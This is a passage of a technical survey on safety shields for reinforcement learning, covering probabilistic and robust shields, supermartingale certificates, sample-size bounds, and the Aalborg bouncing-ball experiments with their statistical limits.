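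ProSh has no model of the system and learns $Q_b$ from experience. If no estimate is off by more than $\Delta$, the expected cost from a starting budget $x_0$ is at most

$$x_0 + \frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

provided that $x_0$ covers the estimated minimum cost at the start. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of only 0.01 per estimate adds up to 2 units of cost. Early in training the error may be large and nobody knows its size, so the formula gives no usable number just when the learner is most likely to fail.

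ProSh nevertheless did well on six simulated robot tasks, each run with three random seeds. Its average cost stayed below the permitted 10 throughout training in two running tasks with a speed limit, and after a few steps in two circling tasks. The other two tasks, which involved driving to a goal past hazards with a cost limit of 5, were harder. ProSh stayed below the limit on average in one, and exceeded it in the other if the spread between seeds is included. PPO-Saute, which also tracks a budget, stayed within the limit more consistently but earned very little reward in the goal tasks.

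A limit on average cost only weakly constrains the cost of a single run. Twenty runs average 10 if 19 have zero cost and one has a cost of 200. The proof that ProSh can reach the best permitted reward covers only deterministic environments, so it does not apply to a ball with random bounces.

Unlike a worst-case shield, a shield that limits the probability of a violation cannot always be safe and also leave every safe policy unchanged. Heck and colleagues prove that, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which no shield can do both. In their example, the limit is 50%, and the system moves to one of two states with equal probability. Each state offers a safe action and an action that leads to failure. A policy that takes the risky action in only one state is within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always fails. A run visits only one of the states, so the shield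 cannot determine what the policy would have done in the other. To be safe, it has to change at least one policy that was within the limit.

Heck and colleagues therefore build shields from a log of past decisions. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions and add the logged decisions one at a time, keeping each one only if the riskiest policy the new shield allows stays within the limit. The order matters, because allowing the risk in one state uses up the allowance for the other. The shield can grow while in use, but only between runs. If it changed during a run, it could allow the risk in whichever of the two states the run reached, which would permit the policy that always fails.

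### Supermartingale certificates

For a system such as a pendulum with Gaussian noise, a supermartingale certificate does without grid cells and bounds the risk with a single function $V$ on the continuous states. The function must be non-negative everywhere and at least 1 in every unsafe state, and in all other states it must not increase on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,V(x_{t+1}) \mid x_t = x\,] \le V(x)$$

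The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from $x_0$ is then at most $V(x_0)$. If we stop each run when it first becomes unsafe, the average of $V$ across runs is still at most $V(x_0)$. Since $V$ is at least 1 in every run stopped as unsafe, the share of unsafe runs is also at most $V(x_0)$. A violation budget uses the same arithmetic.

If the risk of violation is at least $p > 0$ at every step, no such function can start below 1, because a violation is certain to happen eventually. The certificate can then cover only a limited time or the time until the system reaches a target region. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues train neural networks to serve as $V$ for systems such as a noisy inverted pendulum. They check the inequality at finitely many points, with a margin large enough to cover the states in between.

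A simplified pendulum shows how much depends on the choice of $V$. Suppose a controller reduces the angle $x$ by 10% at each step, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5° is then added:

$$x_{t+1} = 0.9\,x_t + w_t, \qquad w_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,0.25)$$

The pendulum starts upright and fails at 10°. With $V(x) = x^2/100$, the average of $V$ rises by at most 0.0025 per step, so the risk over 100 steps is at most 25%. With $V(x) = e^{0.38(x^2-100)}$, the average grows by a factor of exactly 1/0.9 per step, and the bound becomes

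$$0.9^{-100}\, e^{-38} \approx 10^{-12}$$

Both bounds are correctly proved for the same pendulum, but the second is more than a hundred billion times as strong, so a weak certificate is not evidence that a controller is dangerous.

A certificate of this kind applies to one finished policy. It does not show which other actions would be safe, so by itself it is enough to approve a controller but not to shield a learner whose policy is still changing.

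### Robust shields for unknown probabilities

Threshold shields and certificates of this kind need the probabilities of the noise, which engineers often have to estimate from data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces the MDP with a robust MDP, which has a set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ of possible next-state distributions instead of a single one. An opponent picks a distribution from the set, and the next state is then sampled from it. The opponent in the worst-case game is stronger because it chooses the next state directly.

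The first step is to bound the unavoidable risk. Let $U$ be the set of bad states. The worst-case Bellman operator turns any estimate $\beta$ of the risk in each state into a new one:

$$(\mathcal{B}\beta)(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \in U \\[4pt] \displaystyle\inf_{a}\ \sup_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \mu}[\beta(s')] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The controller picks the action with the lowest risk, assuming the opponent then picks the worst permitted distribution. For example, if the data put the probability of failure after an action between 10 and 30%, the operator $\mathcal{B}$ uses 30%. A function $\beta$ that satisfies $\mathcal{B}\beta \le \beta$ in every state is an upper bound on the violation probability under the best policy and the worst permitted distributions.

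The shield then tracks a budget $y$, which starts at the permitted violation probability $p$. With each action $a$, the controller also assigns a budget $v(s')$ to every possible next state, between $\beta(s')$ and 1. The shield allows a random choice of actions and budgets if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(a,v)}\Bigl[\,\sup_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \mu}[v(s')]\,\Bigr] \le y$$

After the step, the budget assigned to the state that actually occurred becomes the new $y$.

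The rule is sound, meaning that every policy the shield allows stays within the limit. The expected budget never rises above $p$, whichever distributions the opponent picks. A bad state always has a budget of 1, because $\beta$ is 1 there. So the probability of having reached a bad state is at most the expected budget, and hence at most $p$. The controller also always has an allowed action, because the action that attains the lowest risk in the Bellman operator always fits the remaining budget.

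If $\beta$ is the exact worst-case risk and the shield works on the full state, the shield is also optimal, meaning that for every policy that is safe in the robust MDP, it allows one with the same reward. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result of Heck and colleagues, because the controller has to allocate its risk budget before the random outcome is known. In their two-state example, the controller can assign the whole budget to one state and none to the other, so the shield no longer needs to know what would have happened in the state the run did not visit.

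If $\beta$ is only an upper bound, some reward may be lost. Let $g$ be the largest gap between $\beta$ and the exact risk, $\beta_0$ the value of $\beta$ at the start, and $B$ a bound on the size of the total reward. The loss is then at most

$$2B\,\frac{g}{g + p - \beta_0}$$

With a gap of 0.001, a limit of 5% and $\beta_0 = 1\%$, the loss is at most about 5% of $B$.

### How many samples the sets need

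To build the sets, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues draw $N$ samples of the next state for every state and action in a simulator. They use these samples to compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for each transition probability, a standard confidence interval for a proportion. If each interval has probability $\tau$ of missing the true value, and the model has $\psi$ transitions, then all the intervals contain their true values with probability at least $1 - \psi\tau$.

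Rare events make this expensive. If a transition never occurs in $N$ samples, the upper end of its interval is

$$1 - (\tau/2)^{1/N}$$

For a model with 10,000 transitions and an overall confidence of 95%, $\tau$ is 5 in a million. A transition that never occurs in 100 samples may still have a probability of up to 12.1%. If it never occurs in 20,000 samples, the limit is 0.06%. A point estimate, which uses the observed frequency as the probability, would be zero in both cases, so a shield built on it would treat the transition as impossible. But an event with a true probability of 1% fails to occur in 100 samples more than a third of the time.

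No number of samples can prove that a transition is impossible. The method therefore assumes either that the engineer knows which transitions can occur, or that every transition that can occur has at least a known minimum probability. It then guarantees, with 95% confidence in the data, that the violation probability is at most $p$. The remaining 5% risk applies to all runs together, because misleading samples would produce a faulty shield that is used in every run.

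The experiments covered two variants each of three environments, with between 10 and 20,000 samples per state and action. In the first environment, a controller fills a data buffer with 20 places, much like a small water tank. At each step, one unit leaves with probability 0.7, and one arrives with probability 0.9 under the fast action or 0.1 under the slow one. The controller must use the fast action no more than 50 times in 100 steps in at least half of its runs, so it could use the fast action at every step in the other half. The other environments are a grid with bombs and a version of Pacman in which the player must avoid a ghost. The shield for Pacman ignores the coins, which reduces the model to 4,624 states.

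The robust shields met the required safety probability in these tests. Shields built on point estimates frequently violated it at small and moderate sample sizes, although they often earned a high reward, for example in Pacman. With very few samples, the sets were sometimes so wide that no robust shield existed, as in a slippery version of Pacman. With more samples, the reward under the robust shields approached the reward under a shield built on the true probabilities.

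The comparison supports the theory, but the measured safety rates are imprecise because each evaluation used only 15 episodes. A single failure changes the rate by 6.7 percentage points, more than the 5% allowance in standard Pacman. The case for the robust shield rests mainly on the proof. The tests are more useful for showing how easily a point estimate can go wrong.

### Learning the probabilities during training

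Hamel-De le Court and colleagues can sample any state and action in a simulator before training starts. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues study the harder case where the data come from the learner's own runs. They assume the possible transitions are known, estimate the transition probabilities during training, and recompute the shield every 1,000 episodes.

The shield then influences the data it is built from. If it blocks an action because little is known about it, the learner never collects the samples that might show the action to be safe. To avoid this, the learner chooses at random from all actions, including blocked ones, in 5% of its decisions. This helps the estimates but leaves the shield not fully active during training.

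Cautious estimates did not always lead to a safe policy. In a test where an aircraft must avoid another that changes altitude at random, the policy learned under the standard robust shield violated the safety property in 8.3% of episodes, although the threshold for each decision was 5%. The look-ahead made almost no difference. States along familiar routes had narrow intervals, so they looked safer than unexplored states, and the shield kept the learner on a mediocre route it already knew. In most decisions no action met the threshold, so the shield allowed the actions that looked least risky.

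Point estimates can also make a shield too cautious. In an environment with a stationary predator, the learner whose shield used point estimates hardly left the area around its starting position. The estimates initially gave all possible outcomes of an action about the same probability, so moving near the predator looked very dangerous until there was enough data to correct them.

### A boat above a waterfall

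In offline reinforcement learning, the learner cannot collect new data and has only a fixed record of an existing controller's decisions and their results. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) tests shields built from such records. One of its four test systems is Wet Chicken, which models a boat on a river that ends in a waterfall.

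The river is a grid of five by five positions. The coordinate $x$ measures how far the boat has drifted towards the waterfall, and $y$ is its position across the river. At each step, the boat can drift, paddle back by one or two positions, or steer left or right by one. If $a_x$ and $a_y$ are the movements from the chosen action, the next position is

$$x' = \mathrm{round}(x + a_x + v + \tau b), \qquad y' = y + a_y$$

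with the current $v = 3y/5$, the turbulence $b = 3.5 - v$, and a random number $\tau$ drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. The current is stronger on one side of the river, and the turbulence is stronger on the other. The boat earns a reward of $x$ per step, so it pays to stay close to the waterfall. If $x$ exceeds 5, the boat falls, receives a large penalty and returns to the start.

Drifting from $x = 3$ takes the boat over the waterfall in 14% of cases on the side with no current, and in 45% at $y = 4$, where the current is 2.4. In both places, paddling back by two rules out a fall in the next step. Because the noise is bounded, an engineer who knew the equations could build a worst-case shield. But the learner knows only which transitions can occur and has to estimate their probabilities from recorded data.

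Galesloot and colleagues put an interval around each estimated probability, using Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a sample average can be from the true mean. For $N$ samples and an error probability $\delta_T$ per transition, the interval extends on either side by

$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_T)}{2N}}$$

For a model with 500 transitions and a total error probability of 10%, the intervals extend 21 percentage points on either side of the estimated probabilities with 100 samples, and 2 points with 10,000. The shield allows an action if, even with the worst probabilities in the intervals, some policy then has more than an 80% chance of reaching the edge of the waterfall without falling.

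The existing controller for Wet Chicken acted almost entirely at random. The researchers repeated each experiment 1,000 times and compared two standard offline learning methods with and without a shield. Across the four systems, the shielded versions generally performed better with small datasets, both on average and in the worst 1% of repetitions. With enough data, the difference mostly disappeared. In the largest system, a Pacman maze with 117,649 states, even the worst 1% of shielded results were better than the unshielded average at every dataset size.

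These results measure rewards, so they are indirect evidence of safety. A policy with a negative score must sometimes reach an unsafe state, because only unsafe states carry negative rewards. The average score of the shielded policies stayed above zero on Wet Chicken, but the boat may still have fallen, because collecting 3 or 4 points per step can offset an occasional fall.

The guarantee also permits repeated falls. It limits the risk from the current state onward and does not count earlier risks, and on this river the boat starts again after every fall. If each approach to the edge used the full 20% allowance, the chance of at least one fall in ten approaches would be 89%. More data can also make a shielded controller perform worse. In some tests, more data narrowed the intervals, so more actions passed the fixed threshold, and the existing controller, which chose largely at random among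 the permitted actions, lost some of its protection.

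## Simulation experiments on the bouncing ball

Between 2019 and 2025, researchers at Aalborg University in Denmark and their co-authors used the bouncing ball in four studies, starting with a learning method and moving on to faster ways of computing a shield. Most of their evidence comes from counting how often the ball dies in simulated runs. These counts can put an upper bound on the death rate, but they can't prove that the ball never dies.

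### Keeping up to three balls alive

In 2019, Jaeger and colleagues compared two new learning methods with the one Uppaal Stratego had used until then. Both new methods divide the state space into regions, which they split further as they gather data. Q-learning estimates future costs directly from the simulated runs, while M-learning first estimates how often an action leads from one region to another, and at what cost.

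Each learner trained on 100 to 10,000 runs and then played 1,000 test runs. The researchers repeated this 50 times with different random seeds. They gave the older method some help, with extra runs to check its progress after each of 20 batches, and they reported only its best variant. These are the median costs after 10,000 training runs:

| Balls | Q-learning | M-learning | Older method |
|---|---|---|---|
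| 1 | 40 | 39 | 160 |
| 2 | 76 | 102 | 6,015 |
| 3 | 128 | 250 | 9,283 |

After 500 training runs, the older method's median costs were 5,050 for one ball, 10,103 for two and 15,155 for three, almost exactly in the ratio 1:2:3. It had probably learned never to hit. An unhit ball goes dead after roughly 25 s, so if a new ball replaces each dead one, four or five die in 120 s. Brorholt (2022), in *Shielded AI for Hybrid Systems*, recorded about 5.06 deaths per run for a player who almost never hit, which comes to 5,060 at a penalty of 1,000 per death. (The caption of that table names the random walk, but the columns count swings and deaths, and the numbers fit the ball.)

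More training often made the older method worse. With two balls, its median cost rose from 254 after 1,000 runs to 6,015 after 10,000. Jaeger and colleagues attribute this to a filtering step that biases the training data optimistically and to the lack of region refinement.

The ranking did not hold in every other simulated system. In a highway scenario with three cars, the older method had the lowest median cost after 10,000 runs (6, compared with 8 for Q-learning and 14 for M-learning). A low cost is also weak evidence of safety, since one death in 1,000 test runs adds no more to the cost than one extra hit per run.

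### A shield built from samples

In 2023, Brorholt and colleagues used simulation to estimate which cells each action can reach. For each cell and action, their program places $n$ evenly spaced points along each dimension of the cell, or $n^k$ points for $k$ variables. It simulates one control period from each point and draws an arrow to every cell where a simulation ends. It then solves the same worst-case game as before. They call this the barbaric method, a term they credit to the computer scientist Oded Maler.

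The program can miss an arrow because it tries only a few of the infinitely many states in a cell. Suppose only the states near one corner of a cell, where the ball is lowest and falling fastest, reach the floor within 0.1 s. With two sample points per dimension, one at each corner of the cell, only one sample bounces, and it produces one arrow. Other states near that corner also bounce, and some may land in a neighboring cell that has no arrow to it.

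To measure how often this happens, the researchers drew 100 million random states, simulated a random action from each, and checked whether the program had the matching arrow. With three points per dimension and cells up to 1 unit wide, it had more than 99% of them. Even so, a run of 1,200 decisions would encounter about 12 missing arrows if 1% were missing. Most do no harm, because the missed cell is usually next to a known one and equally safe. A missing arrow matters only at the edge of the safe set, where the missed cell may be the only unsafe successor.

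### Replacing the noise by its worst value

The program can also miss a successor because the bounce is random. It could sample the noise at regular intervals too, as one more dimension. For the ball, the researchers simplified this by fixing the noise at its most pessimistic value, so every bounce keeps only 85% of the speed.

This is legitimate if the same noise value is the worst one in every state, and if a state that results from better luck is never less safe. The ball comes close to meeting this condition. A weaker bounce leaves it lower and slower at the next decision, and having less energy hardly ever helps. (Timing could make an exception for a ball that only just clears 4 m, because a stronger bounce also changes where the ball is at each decision.)

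The water tank doesn't meet the condition, because the worst case is high inflow near the top and low inflow near the bottom. A shield computed with only one of them would let the tank run dry or overflow, so the program would have to try both extremes.

In the random walk, the player must cover a distance of 1 before a time of 1 has passed. In Brorholt's version, a slow step covers 0.10 and takes 0.12, while a fast step covers 0.17 and takes 0.05. Each of these numbers can vary by up to 0.04 either way. The worst outcome of a step is easy to define because covering less distance in more time never helps. The worst slow step therefore covers 0.06 in 0.16, and the worst fast step covers 0.13 in 0.09.

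With the worst luck throughout, the player can afford two slow steps:

$$2 \times 0.06 + 7 \times 0.13 = 1.03, \qquad 2 \times 0.16 + 7 \times 0.09 = 0.95$$

With three slow steps, the player would still need seven fast ones and finish at 1.11, which is too late. An exact shield therefore allows at least two slow steps, and more if some of the earlier steps go well.

The random walk also needs no sampling, because simple arithmetic gives the rectangle of states that each action can reach from a cell. But a coarse grid can hide a safe strategy. Eight fast steps always win within a time of 0.72, yet with cells 0.05 wide the program found no safe action at the start. Rounding to whole cells lets the opponent turn each fast step into a distance of 0.10 in a time of 0.10, so time runs out after ten steps. With cells 0.02 wide, the program found a safe action at the start.

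### Nineteen minutes or forty-one hours

On a grid with cells 0.01 units wide for the bouncing ball, sampling four points per dimension took 19 minutes. JuliaReach, which encloses all possible successors, took 41 hours to prove a shield safe on the same grid, about 130 times as long.

Sampling can only leave out transitions, which makes the safe set too large, while enclosing can only add them, which makes it too small. The exact shield for that grid must therefore lie between the two results. The two shields largely agreed when overlaid, with the JuliaReach shield slightly more cautious. This agreement supports the sampled shield better than a test run could, but obtaining it took the 41-hour calculation that sampling was meant to avoid.

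The other systems in the study had no such comparison. They included a cruise control, an oil pump that must keep the volume in a tank within limits, and a converter that must turn 10 V into 15 V, to within half a volt. If the program classified the initial state as safe, the researchers tested the shield in a million simulated runs. The table shows some of the results.

| System | Cells | Points per dimension | Computing time | Result |
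|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 900,000 | 2 | 1 min 50 s | unsafe run found |
| Ball | 900,000 | 4 | 2 min 14 s | no unsafe run |
| Ball | 3.6 million | 4 | 19 min | no unsafe run |
| Converter | 310,000 | 2 | 41 s | no unsafe run |
| Converter | 310,000 | 3 | 1 min 50 s | initial state considered unsafe |
| Converter | 1.7 million | 3 | 8 min 59 s | no unsafe run |
| Cruise control | 190,000 | 2 | 1 min 50 s | initial state considered unsafe |
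| Cruise control | 1.5 million | 4 | 35 min 55 s | no unsafe run |
| Oil pump | 280,000 | 2 | 3 min 7 s | initial state considered unsafe |
| Oil pump | 1.1 million | 4 | 5 h 23 min | no unsafe run |

Missing transitions are dangerous in practice. With two points per dimension on the coarser grid, the program missed enough of them to let the ball stop bouncing. Using four points fixed this and took 24 seconds longer.

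On the converter's coarsest grid, the initial state looked safe with two sample points per dimension but unsafe with three or four, because the extra points revealed transitions that let the opponent win. Yet a million runs with the shield built from two points per dimension were all safe.

Two errors probably cancelled out. Coarse cells give the opponent moves that the real converter can't make, and sparse sampling hid some of those moves. The resulting shield may well be safe, but the theorem no longer guarantees that, and nobody could tell this from the clean test. Adding sample points is an easy check, because a shield that disappears under denser sampling depended on missing transitions.

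### What a million clean runs show

If a shielded player loses the ball in a fraction $q$ of runs, the chance that $N$ independent runs are all clean is $(1-q)^N$. At 99% confidence, we can rule out every rate for which this chance is below 1%, which leaves

$$(1-q)^N \ge 0.01 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \le 1 - 0.01^{1/N} \approx \frac{\ln 100}{N} \approx \frac{4.6}{N}$$

For the ball, where a run lasts 120 s, the bound converts into a rate per hour by multiplying by 30.

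| Clean runs | Simulated time | Highest rate per run | Deaths could be as frequent as one every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33 hours | 0.46% | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 14 days | 0.046% | 3 days |
| 1,000,000 | 3.8 years | 0.00046% | 10 months |

After a million safe runs, the violation rate is therefore at most about 4.6 in a million, so the probability of a safe run is at least 99.9995%. Brorholt and colleagues report this figure for the cruise control, the converter and the pump. For the ball they report 99.9999%, which looks like a mistake, because that figure would require 4.6 million safe runs. If the true violation rate were one in a million, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no violations in a million runs, so the test gives only 63% confidence in the 99.9999% figure.

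The limit for the ball is about 0.00014 deaths per hour. Lowering it to one death per million hours would take 138 million runs without a death.

The length of a run matters as much as the number of runs. The study measures the converter's performance over 120 microseconds. If the safety test used runs of the same length, a million of them would add up to two minutes of operation. The limit of 4.6 violations in a million runs, or 99.9995% safety, would then allow up to one violation every 26 seconds for the converter, compared with one every ten months for the ball.

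The experiments used an agent that picks its actions at random to test the shields. A trained agent may avoid danger by itself. The shield would then rarely have to intervene, so a test without safety violations would be weak evidence that the shield works. A random agent proposes unsafe actions more often, which gives the shield more chances to fail.

A random agent isn't a very demanding test for the ball. If it proposes a hit in half of its decisions, it puts a lot of energy into the ball and keeps it away from the edge of the safe set. Brorholt describes a harder test, an agent he calls the layabout, which always proposes the least safe action. For the ball, that presumably means never hitting, so the shield has to make every hit. His model of the random walk also has an "unlucky" setting, which replaces the random noise with its worst value at every step.

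Testing with the worst noise and the least cooperative player helps because random noise rarely comes near its limits. Only one bounce in a hundred keeps less than 85.12% of the ball's speed. If a shield failed only after several such bounces in a row, a million random runs could easily miss the failure. A worst-case test would include such sequences, but finding no failures in it would not give a failure rate per hour.

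Brorholt and colleagues have published the code for their experiments, so others could run these tests. The longest of the original experiments takes around 80 hours.

### Shielding before or after training

The 2023 study also measured how much performance a controller loses when it gets its shield only after training. The clearest numbers are from the cruise control, where the score is the accumulated distance to the car in front and lower is better. A pre-shielded agent scored 6,912, while an agent shielded only after training scored 11,371. If the score adds up the gap in metres over 120 s, the average gaps were 58 m and 95 m.

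One possible reason is that the post-shield chose its replacement actions badly. In this test, when it rejected an action, it picked one of the safe actions at random. Brorholt and colleagues therefore trained three better rules for choosing a replacement, each for 4,000 episodes.

| Rule for the replacement action | Cost | Interventions per run |
|---|---|---|
| random choice | 11,371 | 13.50 |
| fewest interventions | 11,791 | 11.43 |
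| lowest cost | 10,768 | 17.43 |
| the agent's own preference | 11,493 | 14.55 |
| pre-shielded agent, for comparison | 6,912 | none |

Even the rule that aimed for the lowest cost reduced it by only 5%, while pre-shielding reduced it by 39%. Most of the loss must therefore come from the agent's own decisions between interventions, which it learned to make without a shield.

Brorholt's results for the ball show the same problem in more detail. All learners in this table had 12,000 training runs.

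| Player | Hits per run | Deaths per run |
|---|---|---|
| layabout with shield | 69.2 | 0 |
| unshielded, penalty 10 | 0 | 5.06 |
| unshielded, penalty 1,000 | 39.5 | 0.006 |
| post-shielded, penalty 10 | 69.2 | 0 |
| post-shielded, penalty 1,000 | 63.7 | 0 |
| pre-shielded | 36.9 | 0 |

With a penalty of 10, the unshielded agent learned not to hit the ball at all. When a shield was added after training (a post-shield), the shield made all 69 hits. The agent with a penalty of 1,000 played well, losing a ball about once in 170 runs. With a post-shield it lost none, but the number of hits rose by more than half, to 64. The shield intervened in 3.4% of the agent's 1,200 decisions, so it made about 41 of those hits.

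The pre-shielded agent needed fewer hits than any other player that kept the ball alive. It could plan around the shield, for example by hitting the ball when a hit would add a lot of energy, so that the shield would not force a less useful hit later. An unshielded learner could in principle find the same policy, so its worse performance reflects imperfect learning. In the 2023 study, pre-shielded agents also learned the bouncing ball task faster.

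A post-shield is still useful, for example when someone else supplies a finished controller or when retraining is too expensive. But how much it reduces performance depends on how far the controller's learned behavior conflicts with the shield, so a good result with one trained agent is weak evidence that another will also perform well.

### Energy instead of height

The 19-minute calculation became a matter of seconds in 2024, when the researchers changed the coordinates of the grid. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* uses the ball's mechanical energy in place of its height. For a ball of 1 kg, the energy is

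$$E = 9.81\,p + \tfrac{1}{2}v^2$$

The ball's energy stays constant while it is in the air and changes only when it bounces or the player hits it. With energy and velocity as coordinates, 650 cells were enough, compared with 520,000 for height and velocity, and the computing time fell to 1.3 seconds.

The saving comes from preventing the opponent from draining the ball's energy in mid-air. In a grid of heights and velocities, the opponent can shift the ball to the state with the least energy in its cell at every decision. Across a cell of width $w$, the energy varies by about $(9.81 + |v|)\,w$, where $v$ is the ball's velocity. For cells 0.02 units wide and a ball that bounces to 4 m, this averages 0.28 joules. The bounce lasts 1.8 s, or 18 decisions, so the opponent can remove up to 5 joules in mid-air, or 13% of the ball's energy, while the real ball loses none. In a grid of energies, the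 ball stays in the same band until something changes its energy, even if the band is wide.

The shield also has to know whether the ball is high enough to hit, and energy alone doesn't settle this. Adding the velocity does, because energy and velocity together determine the height:

$$p = \frac{E - v^2/2}{9.81}$$

Energy and height look like an equally good pair, but with them the program marks every cell as unsafe. They determine the speed of the ball and not its direction:

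$$v = \pm\sqrt{2\,(E - 9.81\,p)}$$

Each cell then contains both rising and falling balls, and the opponent can choose between them at every decision. When a ball starts to rise after a bounce, the opponent can replace it with one that is falling at the same height and speed. That ball bounces again almost at once and loses more energy. The opponent can repeat this until the ball is dead, and the player never gets a chance to hit it because it never climbs back to 4 m.

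Changing coordinates doesn't weaken the safety proof. If $f$ converts a state to the new coordinates, the successors of a new state $t$ are

$$\delta_T(t,a) = f\bigl(\delta_S(f^{-1}(t),a)\bigr)$$

The program converts the state back to the original coordinates, runs the system for one period and converts the result to the new coordinates. If several original states correspond to $t$, as with energy and height, the program has to follow all of them. The resulting shield is safe but may allow no actions. The 1.3-second shield for the ball still relied on sampled arrows, so it has the same weakness as the 2023 version.

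The harmonic oscillator, in which a point circles the origin, is the clearest example of a good choice of coordinates. A square grid leaves no safe cells for this system. In polar coordinates, the state is an angle and a radius $r = \sqrt{x^2 + y^2}$. The angle changes by 1.2 radians per period and the radius stays constant, so each cell leads only to cells with the same range of radii, and the opponent can no longer move the point inward. The edge of the disc-shaped obstacle also has a constant radius, so it fits the grid exactly.

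The satellite adds controls to this system. It can increase or reduce its radius by 1% per step and must avoid several discs. Polar coordinates cut the grid from 176,400 to 27,300 cells and the time from 2 minutes 41 seconds to 10 seconds. The reduction is smaller than for the ball because only the central obstacle lines up with the new grid.

For the cart-pole, the researchers knew of no useful quantity that stays constant. They started with a grid of 20 by 20 cells, which was too coarse for a shield, and stopped the game after three steps instead of solving it fully. This gave a rough outline of the safe set. They fitted a curve through the middle of it,

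$$c(\theta) = -141.7\,\theta^3 - 4.55\,\theta$$

and replaced the pole's angular velocity $\omega$ by its distance from the curve, $\omega - c(\theta)$. In these coordinates, the edges of the safe set are flatter, and 400 cells did the work of 900. Both shields took less than a second to compute, so the example mainly shows that a coordinate change can be found without knowing the physics.

Agents also learned to play with and without a shield. On average, they needed 36.6 hits per run under the energy-based shield, 37.6 under the height-based shield and 39.9 without a shield. The researchers conclude that the new shields consistently improved performance, but for the ball the two shields differed by only one hit, and the researchers report no spread between training runs. The new coordinates helped the shield but not the learner, since agents that also learned in them needed 39.1 hits under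 the energy-based shield.

The ball's large saving depends on the toy model having no air resistance. In the version of this grid that the group used in 2025, each energy band is 4 joules wide, and a ball that peaks at 4 m has about ten bands' worth of energy. With even slight air resistance, the opponent could place the ball at the bottom of its band at each decision and let it slip into the next band down. The ball could then lose all its energy within about a second of flight. Designers of a real machine would need a nearly constant quantity, and either bands narrow enough or control periods long enough that the remaining losses don't matter.

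### From a research program to a tool

The researchers had to write the sampling code for the first shields by hand for each system. In 2025, Brorholt and colleagues built the method into Uppaal Coshy, a tool that computes a shield for any system the user can model in Uppaal. The user supplies the safety property, the range of each variable and the number of cells.

This convenience came with a change in how the program handles noise. The program can't easily detect where randomness enters an arbitrary model, so it no longer picks the worst value. It lets the simulator draw the noise at random and repeats each simulation $m$ times. For the ball, the researchers used three points per dimension and $m = 1$, which gives nine simulations per cell and action. If the ball bounces in all nine, there is a 46% chance that it keeps at least 86% of its speed every time. Neighbouring cells have their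 own samples, which may fill some of the gaps, but the new shield lacks the protection that the pessimistic bounce gave the 2023 shield.

The tool also accepts unbounded noise, such as normally distributed noise, for which the exact game has no safe states. This is possible because any finite sample has a largest deviation, usually around three standard deviations for 180 draws, and the shield in effect treats anything larger as impossible. The user can raise $m$ to catch rarer events, but no value of $m$ gives a worst-case guarantee.

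The user must also choose whether to declare states outside the grid safe or unsafe. The ball has no obvious maximum speed, so a hit can take it beyond the range the user has specified. If the user declares those states unsafe, the shield forbids hitting a ball that is already fast, even though such a ball is in no danger of dying. Declaring them safe removes this restriction, which someone who looked only at the finished shield could easily mistake for a consequence of the ball's physics.

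A grid with more than a million cells takes up a lot of memory, which matters on a small controller. The tool therefore includes an algorithm, CAAP, that merges neighbouring cells. It picks a cell and expands it into a larger rectangle, one dimension at a time. All cells in the rectangle must allow the same actions, and the rectangle must not overlap a finished one or cut another region into pieces that no longer form a single rectangle. When the rectangle can't grow any further, the algorithm moves on to the next cell. A decision tree then stores the rectangles, so that the controller can find the right one with a few comparisons.

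| System | Time to compute the shield | Original cells | Regions after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, height and velocity | 218 s | 1,430,000 | 2,972 |
| Ball, energy and velocity | 5 s | 1,300 | 79 |
| Converter | 1,430 s | 136,800 | 571 |
| Random walk | 82 s | 40,000 | 60 |
| Water tank | 0.1 s | 168 | 24 |

The change of coordinates thus contributes more than merging to the small size of the ball's smallest shield. Half of the cells in both ball grids belong to the mode for a dead ball, so they are easy to merge. The merged shield allows exactly the same actions as the original, so compression adds no risk, but it also preserves any mistakes from the sampling.

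With the height-based shield, a learner needed 34.6 ± 0.6 hits per run and kept the ball alive in all 10,000 test runs. A learner that optimized only for cost never hit the ball and lost it in every run. The researchers put the shielded player's risk of losing the ball at no more than 0.053% per run, with 99% confidence. This bound is slightly higher than the 0.046% in the earlier table because they use a two-sided interval. At 30 runs per hour, a risk of 0.053% would mean one dead ball every 63 hours on average. The 2025 test is therefore about a hundred times weaker than the 2023 test, although the tool's random sampling makes thorough testing more important.

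## What safety costs in performance

A shield that was active during learning did not reduce the bouncing-ball player's performance, since that player needed fewer hits than an unshielded one. The ball is a favourable case, however. Researchers have also compared shields with other safe-learning methods on cart-poles, hill-climbing cars and simple vehicles, where safety reduced the reward by anywhere from nothing to about four fifths.

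Most of the shields in these comparisons use a backup controller instead of a grid. This controller is known to keep the system safe when it starts from certain states. Before allowing each proposed action, the shield checks whether the controller could still keep the system safe afterward. How much reward the learner loses depends largely on how good the backup controller is.

### Checking for a way back

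Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, proposed this check for systems with known equations and no noise. It needs a verified set, a region in which the backup controller provably keeps the system safe forever. If the backup controller of a car simply brakes, for example, the verified set could contain every state in which the car stands still clear of obstacles. At each decision, the shield does the following:

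1. It simulates the learned policy's proposed action for one step.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates the backup controller for up to $N$ steps.
3. If this simulated run reaches the verified set without passing through an unsafe state, the shield carries out the proposed action.
4. Otherwise, it carries out the backup controller's action.

Suppose a car drives towards a wall at 5 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s² and makes a decision every 0.1 s. It needs 6.25 m to stop. At 7 m from the wall, the shield lets the learned policy hold its speed, because the car will still be 6.5 m away after that step. At 6.5 m, the shield overrides that action and brakes, because another step at 5 m/s would leave only 6 m. It returns control to the policy as soon as a proposed action would leave enough room to stop.

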